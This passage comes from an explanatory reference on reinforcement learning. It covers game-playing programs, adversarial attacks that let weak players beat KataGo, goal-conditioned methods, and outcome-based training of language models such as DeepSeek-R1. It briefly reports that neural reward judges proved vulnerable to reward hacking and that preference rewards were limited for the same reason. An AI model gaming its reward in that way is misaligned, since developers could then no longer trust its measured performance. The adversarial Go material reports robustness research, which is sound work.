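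Much of this strength came from searching during the game. With search, the 40-day program had an Elo rating of 5,185. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, quite late.

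Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed most of the design specific to Go when they built AlphaZero, which they described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They dropped the board rotations and reflections, which don't work in chess because pawns only move forward, and allowed for draws. They used the same search settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the exploration noise to the number of legal moves. Each game still had a separately trained network and its own encoding of the board and moves.

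In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of the Go program AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, 60–40. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but it made up for the difference by using its network to choose which lines to examine. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong in these games. Researchers later tried to teach some of its chess concepts to grandmasters.

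MuZero's search uses a learned model in place of the rules of the game. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. In MuZero, one part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third predicts the move probabilities and the value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network did from a real position. Training makes these predictions match what happened over the next five steps and what the search recommended. The hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions, because training doesn't require it to be a picture of the board.

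MuZero still received the list of legal moves for the current position, and the real game still applied the rules and determined the winner. It had to learn only what the moves in its lookahead would lead to. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased from 0.1 to 10 seconds a move, but in the Atari games, more than about 100 simulations didn't help. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model it had learned was less accurate there.

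### What the games provided

These programs played games with exact rules and a clear winner, and they could practise quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. The same number of ten-minute laboratory experiments, run one after another, would take 93 years. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games. MuZero can learn a model where nobody has written down the rules, but it needs experience to learn from. Its main Atari results used 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed.

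Even in Go, the score isn't well defined under human scoring conventions if the players stop before settling the boundaries of their territory. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position. Few activities outside games have a comparable rule. Mathematics is one exception because it has proof checkers, which AlphaProof uses.

StarCraft II has a simulator and a clear winner, but human data was still very important there. Players see only part of the map, the result comes after thousands of decisions, and random orders to dozens of units seldom add up to a strategy. AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, first imitated recordings of human games and then improved through RL, with a penalty for moving too far from the human style. Its developers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what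 it contributed. Without human data, AlphaStar was far weaker than the full system, and even weaker than a version that only imitated people. A clear winner was therefore not enough to make learning from scratch work at that scale.

### How weak players beat superhuman programs

In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but actual self-play may fall well short. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, an open-source Go program trained the same way as AlphaZero and far stronger than any person. They trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for weaknesses in this one opponent instead of learning to play Go well.

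The first adversary exploited the scoring rule. It got KataGo to pass too early and then passed as well, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary's few leftover stones kept KataGo from counting territory that a human player would have considered KataGo's. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A simple rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

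A second adversary, trained against KataGo with that rule in place, found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beat the ordinary version of KataGo in 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

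A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a very large head start. Other players have used the attack against several other top programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. In a test with a little search, the new KataGo won all 50 games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47% of its games against a version of KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

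Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More training on attack positions.** KataGo continued this training, and its developer added examples of newer attacks. Another retrained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo defeated all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of its computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move.
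- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. The researchers trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It fell to the ring attack too.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched for longer, but they didn't help when the shape of the ring changed slightly. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, and even novices can learn the defence from an explanation.

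Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They inferred this by elimination and didn't test it directly, but the explanation is plausible. A program that only plays itself trains only on positions that its own style leads to, and if both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake. The imitators in the previous section had a similar problem with unfamiliar situations. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents, as AlphaStar did, which might expose more weaknesses but would need more computation.

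## How can a target state serve as the goal?

Few tasks outside games have a clear winner, but an engineer can often describe the state a system should bring about, such as a box on a marked spot or a car at the station. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ selects an action $a$ based on the current state $s$ and a description of the target state, the goal $g$. The same network can therefore drive a car to the station or to the hospital, depending on the goal it is given.

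The idea predates modern neural networks. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm for goals that keep changing. The algorithm reused much of what it learned about one goal for other goals, and it did better than ordinary Q-learning in a fairly large artificial test environment.

### Scoring an attempt against a goal

The reward usually depends only on whether the system is close enough to the goal. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, a paper on robot arms, write it as

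$$r(s_t, a_t, g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert m(s_{t+1}) - g \rVert \le \epsilon \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m(s)$ picks out the part of the state that the goal describes. If the task is to push a box, $m(s)$ is the position of the box and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance of a few centimetres. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_g,\; \tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \cdot, g)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, g)\Big]$$

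This is the reinforcement learning objective from the first section, averaged over goals drawn from a distribution $p_g$. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is minus the number of steps that end outside the tolerance. In a 50-step attempt, a robot that gets the box to its spot on step 20 and leaves it there has a return of −19, and a robot that never gets it there has a return of −50. The robot therefore does best by getting the box there quickly and leaving it there. Anything that $m(s)$ leaves out has no effect on the return, so knocking a glass off the table on the way doesn't lower it.

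The value function takes the goal as an input too, so $V(s, g)$ estimates the return from state $s$ if the system pursues goal $g$. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) showed how one network can learn these values for many goals, using a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 elsewhere. They start from a table of known values with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They compress it into a short list of numbers for each state, $\phi(s)$, and another for each goal, $\psi(g)$, which is possible because neighbouring goals have similar values. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products approximately recovers $V(s,g)$. Two networks then learn to produce these lists, including for states and goals that were missing from the table. In one test, this was about ten times faster than training a network on the values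 directly.

Schaul and colleagues trained a system on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the values it learned also led it to goals in the fourth. The test favored the system because they supplied the correct values for the training goals, and because the system had already encountered the fourth room's squares as states, though never as goals.

### Learning from attempts that missed

The 0 or −1 reward is sparse, so a near miss earns the same reward as an attempt that ends far from the target. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by treating a failed attempt to reach one state as a successful attempt to reach the state where it ended.

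"Hindsight Experience Replay" explains the idea with a puzzle. The system sees a string of $n$ bits and a target string, and each action flips one bit. Suppose the string is 0000, the target is 1011, and the system makes four flips without matching the target.

| Step | State before | Bit flipped | State after | Reward for goal 1011 | Reward for goal 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 2nd | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
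| 2 | 0100 | 4th | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0101 | 3rd | 0111 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0111 | 2nd | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

Hindsight experience replay works as follows:

1. The system makes an attempt at the original goal and stores every step with that goal and its reward.
2. The program picks a state that the attempt did reach, here 0011, and stores the steps again with this state as the goal and the rewards recalculated.
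3. The network trains on a random mixture of both kinds of record.

The second record is as accurate as the first, because the goal affects what the system does but not how the world responds. Flipping the third bit of 0101 gives 0111 whatever the system was aiming for. The learning algorithm does have to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Q-learning can, because it estimates each action's return from the reward and the best estimate at the next state $s'$:

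$$Q(s, a, g) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the goal 0011, and attempts that end on arrival, the last flip in the table has a value of 0, and the one before it has a value of −1 + 0 = −1. The first flip wasted a move by changing a bit that was already right. It led to 0100, three flips from the goal, so its value is −3. Flipping the third or fourth bit first would have had a value of −1. Once the system has estimated these values from other attempts, it can learn to avoid the wasted flip, even though that flip was part of an attempt that now counts as a success.

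Q-learning with a neural network solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits without hindsight, but solved it with 50 bits when hindsight was added. A string of 13 bits has 8,192 possible values, and a 13-flip attempt visits at most 13 of them, so a system that ignores the target still hits it about once in 630 attempts. With 50 bits and 50 flips, it would hit the target about once in 20 trillion attempts. The trained system must therefore reach targets that never came up in training. It can do so because the network takes both the state and the goal as input, and the same rule, to flip a bit that differs between them, works for every target.

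Hindsight also matters less when chance successes are common. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) applied hindsight to policy-gradient methods. With 8 bits, methods without hindsight also learned excellent policies, though one version with hindsight did so more than 400 training batches sooner, before its performance declined. With 16 bits, hindsight made learning stable and efficient.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to hit a puck so that it slid to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. An off-policy algorithm for continuous movements solved none of these tasks by itself. It made some progress with a bonus for visiting rare states, but only on sliding, and solved all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight. For the pick-up task, they started half the training attempts with the box in the gripper, but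 later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. Hindsight also helped when the arm was trained on only one goal, but training on many goals was faster, even if only one of them mattered.

The same experiments also tested rewards based on distance to the target, which give the robot feedback as it gets closer. Every simple reward of this kind failed on all three tasks, with or without hindsight. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that such a reward differs too much from the actual test of success, and that it penalizes clumsy early attempts. A robot that loses reward whenever it pushes the box the wrong way may learn not to touch the box, and they saw this happen.

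The proportion of relabelled records affects performance. Relabelling each step with four or eight states from later in the same attempt worked best. With more than eight, performance fell because too few records kept the original goal. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar balance after adding hindsight to an AlphaZero-style program. The program still had difficulty learning from the sparse reward when too few records were relabelled, and its learning became less stable when too many were.

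### Estimating which states are within reach

Hindsight replay still needs a person to write the reward, including which part of the state counts and how close to the target it must be. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that doesn't need a hand-written reward. The system learns from just a log of what it did to estimate how likely it is to be in a given state later if it takes a given action now.

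Training takes a state $s$ and action $a$ from the log and pairs them with a state $g^+$ from later in the same attempt. A random draw decides how much later, with short gaps more likely than long ones. It also pairs them with a state $g^-$ from a random point in the log. A network learns a score $f$ that tells the real pairs from the random ones, by maximising the average of

$$\ln \sigma\big(f(s,a,g^+)\big) + \ln\big(1 - \sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\big)$$

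where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the score into a probability that the pair is real. The score comes from two lists of numbers, $f = \phi(s,a) \cdot \psi(g)$, much as in Schaul and colleagues' method. Comparing real examples with false ones is called contrastive learning, hence the name contrastive RL.

If real and random pairs are equally common, the odds that a pair is real are $p(g \mid s,a)$ to $p(g)$, where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the chance of drawing $g$ as a later state after action $a$, and $p(g)$ is the chance of drawing it from the log in general. The best possible score is the logarithm of these odds:

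$$f^*(s,a,g) = \ln \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

Suppose a car is at a junction, and the station makes up 5% of all the later states in the log. It makes up 30% of the later states after left turns and 10% after right turns. Dividing by 5% and taking the logarithm gives scores of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for left and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for right, so a policy with the station as its goal turns left. The 5% shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Nobody had to define a distance to the station or decide what counts as arriving.

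Eysenbach and colleagues prove that $p(g \mid s,a)$ equals the return when the reward is the probability of being at the goal on the next step. The method is therefore a form of reinforcement learning, even though the program never computes this reward. However, the estimate describes how the system behaved in the log, while it was pursuing many different goals, rather than how it would behave if it were pursuing $g$. Training addresses this by alternating between improving the estimates, improving the policy and collecting new data. Their proof that this process converges needs an extra step that discards some of the examples.

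A person may care about only one difficult goal. It seems sensible to have the system practise on easier goals first, but Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, had theirs attempt the hard goal every time. They used three simulated robot tasks and a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each robot task, or in 400,000 at the maze. Contrastive RL first succeeded after the following number of attempts, averaged over five runs:

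| Task | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block into a bin | 9,329 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

The robot received no demonstrations, intermediate goals or rewards. Before it had ever succeeded, it learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. The robot solved the block task differently in separate runs, pushing and flicking the block in one and gently picking it up in another. The method did better than both a version that practised on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people and an algorithm trained on a detailed reward.

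This is surprising, because until the system has reached the goal, its estimates for that goal are little more than guesses. Liu and colleagues say they lack a theory of why the method works, but their experiments offer some hints. The way the network represents states was important. The system collected data only for the hard goal, but results got worse when the policy also trained on that goal alone, without other states from the log as additional goals.

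Larger networks have extended these results. Most reinforcement learning papers use networks of about two to five layers, but Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used up to 1,024. On simulated walking and object-handling tasks, again without demonstrations or rewards, deeper networks improved the performance of contrastive RL 2- to 50-fold and produced new kinds of behaviour. The largest multiples partly reflect low starting points, since a success rate can rise 50-fold only if it starts at 2% or below. Still, the results suggest that small networks caused some of the failures that people had attributed to the lack of a reward.

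### Imitating one's own attempts

Once a program has relabelled its attempts, it could skip the rewards and simply copy them. Goal-conditioned supervised learning does this. Each record contains a state, the action taken there and a state $g'$ that the system reached later, and training looks for

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s_t, a_t, g')}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, g')\big]$$

This method uses the behaviour-cloning objective with the target state as an extra input. Each of the system's own attempts serves as a demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended. The method belongs to both families in this reference because it copies actions but can start without human data and lets a person choose the outcome.

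Copying is stable and simple, but it also copies mistakes. In the bit-flipping attempt, the record for goal 0011 includes the wasted first flip, which supervised learning treats as correct. Q-learning would have given that flip a low value. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a robot sets out for point B and ends at point C, relabelling makes the trip a good example of how to reach C but discards the evidence that it was a bad way to reach B. Early habits can then reinforce themselves. The paper's method copies the trip as a route to C and, if C is far from B by a learned measure of similarity, also lowers the estimated chance that those actions lead to B. The paper reports results equal to or better than those of the leading relabelling methods on a range of tasks.

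Another way to avoid copying bad habits is to start with better attempts. *GCIMOPT* (Goikoetxea and Palacián, 2026) uses a mathematical solver to compute thousands of optimal trajectories in minutes on a laptop, then relabels the states along the way as goals, which gives about ten times as much data. Any part of a shortest route is also a shortest route between its ends, so relabelling does much less harm here. The trained networks steered simulated quadcopters, a robot arm and a cart balancing a pole, and ran between 97 and 6,278 times faster than the solver. However, the solver needs equations for how the system moves, and these are often unavailable for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

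Return-conditioned models replace the target state with a target return. Developers label each recorded action with the total reward that followed it, and the model learns to predict the action from the state and that total. To get good behaviour, a person then specifies a high return. The model imitates the actions that preceded good results in the data, but those actions did not always cause the results.

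Suppose a log covers two million people who each had £10. One million kept the money, and the other million each spent it on a lottery ticket. One of them won £5 million. Everyone in the log who ended up with £5 million had bought a ticket, so a model that receives £5 million as its target buys a ticket every time. On average, a ticket returns £5, while keeping the money returns £10. In symbols, with $R$ for the return, the model learns

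$$P(a \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(R)}$$

which is how often people with that result had taken action $a$. A choice between actions should depend on $\mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$, the average result of taking each one. The two agree when chance plays no part, because repeating the same actions then brings the same result.

Target states can mislead a copying system in the same way. Suppose a robot's log contains 1,000 jumps over a ditch, of which 100 succeeded, and 20 walks across a bridge, all of which succeeded. Jumps make up 83% of the 120 attempts that reached the far side, so a system that copies those attempts jumps 83% of the time and gets across only 25% of the time. Relabelling turns the 900 failed jumps into successful attempts to reach the ditch, and none of them makes the system less likely to jump when the goal is the far side. Contrastive RL would favour the bridge, because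 it compares how often each action led to the far side, which is 10% for jumping and 100% for the bridge.

### Planning towards a goal

A system can also plan how to reach its goal. For this it needs a world model, such as MuZero's, which is a network that predicts what each action leads to. The planner generates several sequences of actions, runs each one through the model, and picks the one the model predicts will end nearest the goal. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

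Small prediction errors add up over a long sequence, so some planners choose a series of intermediate targets and head for one at a time. *Skipper*, a planner in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, breaks long tasks into shorter ones this way. The targets come from a generative model, which produces new states resembling those it was trained on. Some of these states are impossible, and others can't be reached yet, such as a room whose key the system has not found. According to the thesis, most planners of this kind use such targets without checking them. If the planner treats a spot behind a solid wall as a shortcut to the exit, the system may keep walking into the wall.

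Relabelling can make this worse because every relabelled goal is a state the system reached. A network trained mostly on these goals has few examples of unreachable ones, so it may not learn to give them a low value. The thesis adds a second network that estimates whether a target is feasible, so that the planner can reject infeasible ones. This considerably improved the performance of several kinds of planner.

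Robots also waste practice on impossible goals. Some set their own training goals by generating images of possible scenes, and these images can show objects floating in the air or sunk into a table. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) built physical constraints into the image model and chose goals by how plausible and reachable they seemed. The average distance between the final state and the goal fell from 0.22 to about 0.10 in a reaching task, from 0.11 to 0.04 in pushing and from 0.13 to 0.07 in picking up and placing. Both the image model and the choice of goals changed, so the choice of goals alone may not account for the whole improvement. Writing the constraints also takes some knowledge of physics, and they differ from task to task.

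### Why robots still use demonstrations

Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their policy for picking up a box from the simulator to a real robot arm, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts. In the simulator the policy had received the box's exact position, but on the real arm it had to rely on estimates from a camera. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all 5. Five attempts is a small sample, but the improvement shows how a policy that looks perfect in simulation can fail on a real robot when its observations are less accurate.

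In the recent paper *ACDC*, Wang and colleagues build on hindsight replay by changing which past attempts the robot learns from. Their method favours varied attempts early in training, then, as the success rate rises, gives more weight to attempts that ended near their goals. They report faster learning and higher final success rates than with earlier ways of choosing attempts.

The number of attempts is still a serious obstacle outside a simulator. If each attempt at the peg task took a minute on a real robot, including the time to put the peg back, the 15,895 attempts before the first success would take 11 days without a break. A few demonstrations can shorten the search.

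*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents Cago, a method that uses a demonstration as a series of goals, so the robot doesn't have to copy it. The program counts how often the robot has come close to each state in the demonstration and finds the furthest state it reaches regularly. If the robot can reliably get to step 80 of a 200-step demonstration, and the window extends 10% of the demonstration's length on each side, the next goal comes from somewhere between steps 60 and 100. The robot heads for that goal and then explores from there, guided by a second policy that does imitate the demonstrations. These attempts train a world model, in which the goal-reaching policy gets most of its practice.

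Starting the robot partway through a demonstration would be more direct, and Swamy relies on this to prove that practicing from an expert's states can greatly reduce the interaction needed. But Duan and colleagues note that on a real robot it is often impossible to recreate the speed and momentum of every part at a given moment. *Cago* only needs to reproduce the start of a demonstration. On several tasks with sparse rewards, it learned from less experience and ended up performing better than other methods that use demonstrations.

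It also uses the demonstrations to train a separate network that predicts the finished scene from the current one. The policy takes that prediction as its goal, because in a new situation nobody can give the robot the exact final state, with every object already in place.

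## How are language models trained on outcomes, and what does it add?

A language model can also learn from results if a program can check its answers, a method called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers agree that RLVR raises scores in mathematics and programming, but disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

### One round of training

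For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a round of RLVR goes as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts, often 8 or 16. Each contains a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it runs the code on a set of tests instead.
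3. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely.

The size of the change depends on how an attempt compares with the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used rule for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Attempt $i$ out of $G$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

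where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success causes a larger change.

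Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even if it had nothing to do with the result. Comparing attempts partly corrects for this. Suppose both right attempts and three of the six wrong ones check for double counting. Leaving aside differences in length, the advantages of those five attempts add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 = +1.73$, so the check becomes more likely. For a phrase that appears in all eight attempts, the advantages add up to zero.

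In the version of GRPO that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives, each token in attempt $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average of this quantity over the tokens of each attempt, then over the attempts in the group, then over the problems. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so that one batch of attempts can't change the model too much. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a correct attempt started with a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% doesn't increase the quantity being maximised. Some versions also subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model departs from a reference model.

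*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a popular variant that allows larger increases than decreases in a token's probability, because a 20% limit would let a token at 1% rise only to 1.2%. DAPO also divides each token's push by the number of tokens in the whole group instead of the length of its own attempt. Under the original formula, each token in a wrong 10,000-token attempt gets a tenth of the push it would get in a 1,000-token one, so training discourages long wrong attempts less than short ones.

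Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually train a second network, a value function, to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that this network is usually about as large as the model itself, and that the prediction is hard because a model that reasons at length may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a value function. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning.

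Because each attempt is compared with the group's average, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. All the rewards and their mean are 0, so every advantage is 0. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time. The model also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds, so DAPO keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

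### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek wanted to know how far this training could go without examples of good reasoning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate example answers. It used a short template to instruct the model to give its reasoning first and then its answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically, and it didn't use neural networks as judges because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking.

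Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer out of 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%. The model's attempts grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although it was not rewarded for length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

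DeepSeek started from a trained base model, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch. DeepSeek says that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many traces of reasoning, and that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that a developer can leave out demonstrations at the last stage, after a base model has been trained to imitate an enormous number of them.

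R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly outside the subjects it had trained on. DeepSeek therefore added demonstrations when training DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, for reasons it described as mainly product-driven. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct attempts in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-R1 learned to imitate a few thousand of these examples before RL began.

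In the first round of RL, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek then collected the model's best attempts and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples for another round of imitation, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The second round of RL partly used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

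| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | Competitive programming, Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 1444 |
| R1 after the first demonstrations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 1534 |
| R1 after the first RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 1687 |
| R1 after more imitation | 78.1 | 78.1 | 1746 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 2029 |

The model that had only the first demonstrations followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but did much worse on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. RL recovered most of the difference, but the final model, R1, still scored lower than R1-Zero on some tests, including a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). These results fit DeepSeek's suspicion that human examples can restrict a model's reasoning, but the two models differ in many other ways.

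### Longer tasks with tools

Unlike DeepSeek-R1, an agent can use a calculator or a search engine. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt their policy. An agent built on a language model also has a harness, a program that calls the model, carries out its tool commands and adds the results to the text the model reads next.

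The training method needs few changes. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The model reads the bug report, opens some files, edits one, runs a test, sees an error and edits again. The whole sequence, perhaps hundreds of commands long, counts as one attempt. When the model stops, the verifier runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then computes the advantage by comparing the rewards of several such attempts. *AgentMath* (2025) applies the GRPO formula in this way to models that solve mathematics problems with tools. Developers normally exclude the tools' output from the update because the model didn't write it.

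Time is a bigger obstacle. Training R1-Zero took about 5.3 million attempts ($32 \times 16 \times 10{,}400$). If each one lasted an hour, 10,000 machines in parallel would need 22 days. DeepSeek had 8,000 bug-fixing problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, but checking solutions took so long that it did little large-scale RL on software. As a result, R1 did only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering tests.

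SWE-RL, an early project on software repair, used a reward that took less computation. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it scored the model's fix by its similarity to the one programmers had made, and the trained model solved 41.0% of a human-checked set of real software problems. But this reward partly measures imitation, and a correct fix that looks different may score badly.

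Success is also rarer on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 50-step task in 7.7% of attempts and a 200-step task in about 1 in 28,000. Nearly every group of attempts at the longer task would contain only failures. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes succeeds more often, and developers can start training on shorter tasks, but the reward still arrives only at the end.

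### One bit per attempt

A common complaint about RLVR is that it extracts very little information from each attempt. A result of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. If the chance of success is $p$, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A right-or-wrong verdict carries 1 bit of information on average when the model has a 50% chance of being right, and 0.08 bits when it has a 1% chance. An agent might work for hours and write 30,000 tokens to receive a fraction of a bit, which training then spreads over all 30,000 tokens. Across the whole of R1-Zero's training, the verdicts on its answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than 0.7 megabytes. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, with the correct next token provided at each step.

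One reply is that these bits concern what matters, which is whether the answer is right. A demonstration of 10,000 tokens specifies 10,000 choices, but most affect only the wording. A base model that already knows the mathematics may need only a little information about which of its habits lead to correct answers. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% shows that 0.7 megabytes can be enough to change a model a great deal, though not that it would be enough to teach the model a subject it had never read about.

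Developers can also get more training signal from each attempt. They can choose problems that the model solves about half the time, whose results are least predictable, or they can reward more than the final answer. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a signal based on agreement between attempts. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 6.0 percentage points over ordinary GRPO (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6), with nearly the same training time.

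Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, went further and ignored the answer altogether. Their program sorts the steps of a chain of thought into types, such as planning or calculating, and draws a map with a link between two types whenever one follows the other. The reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}C + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

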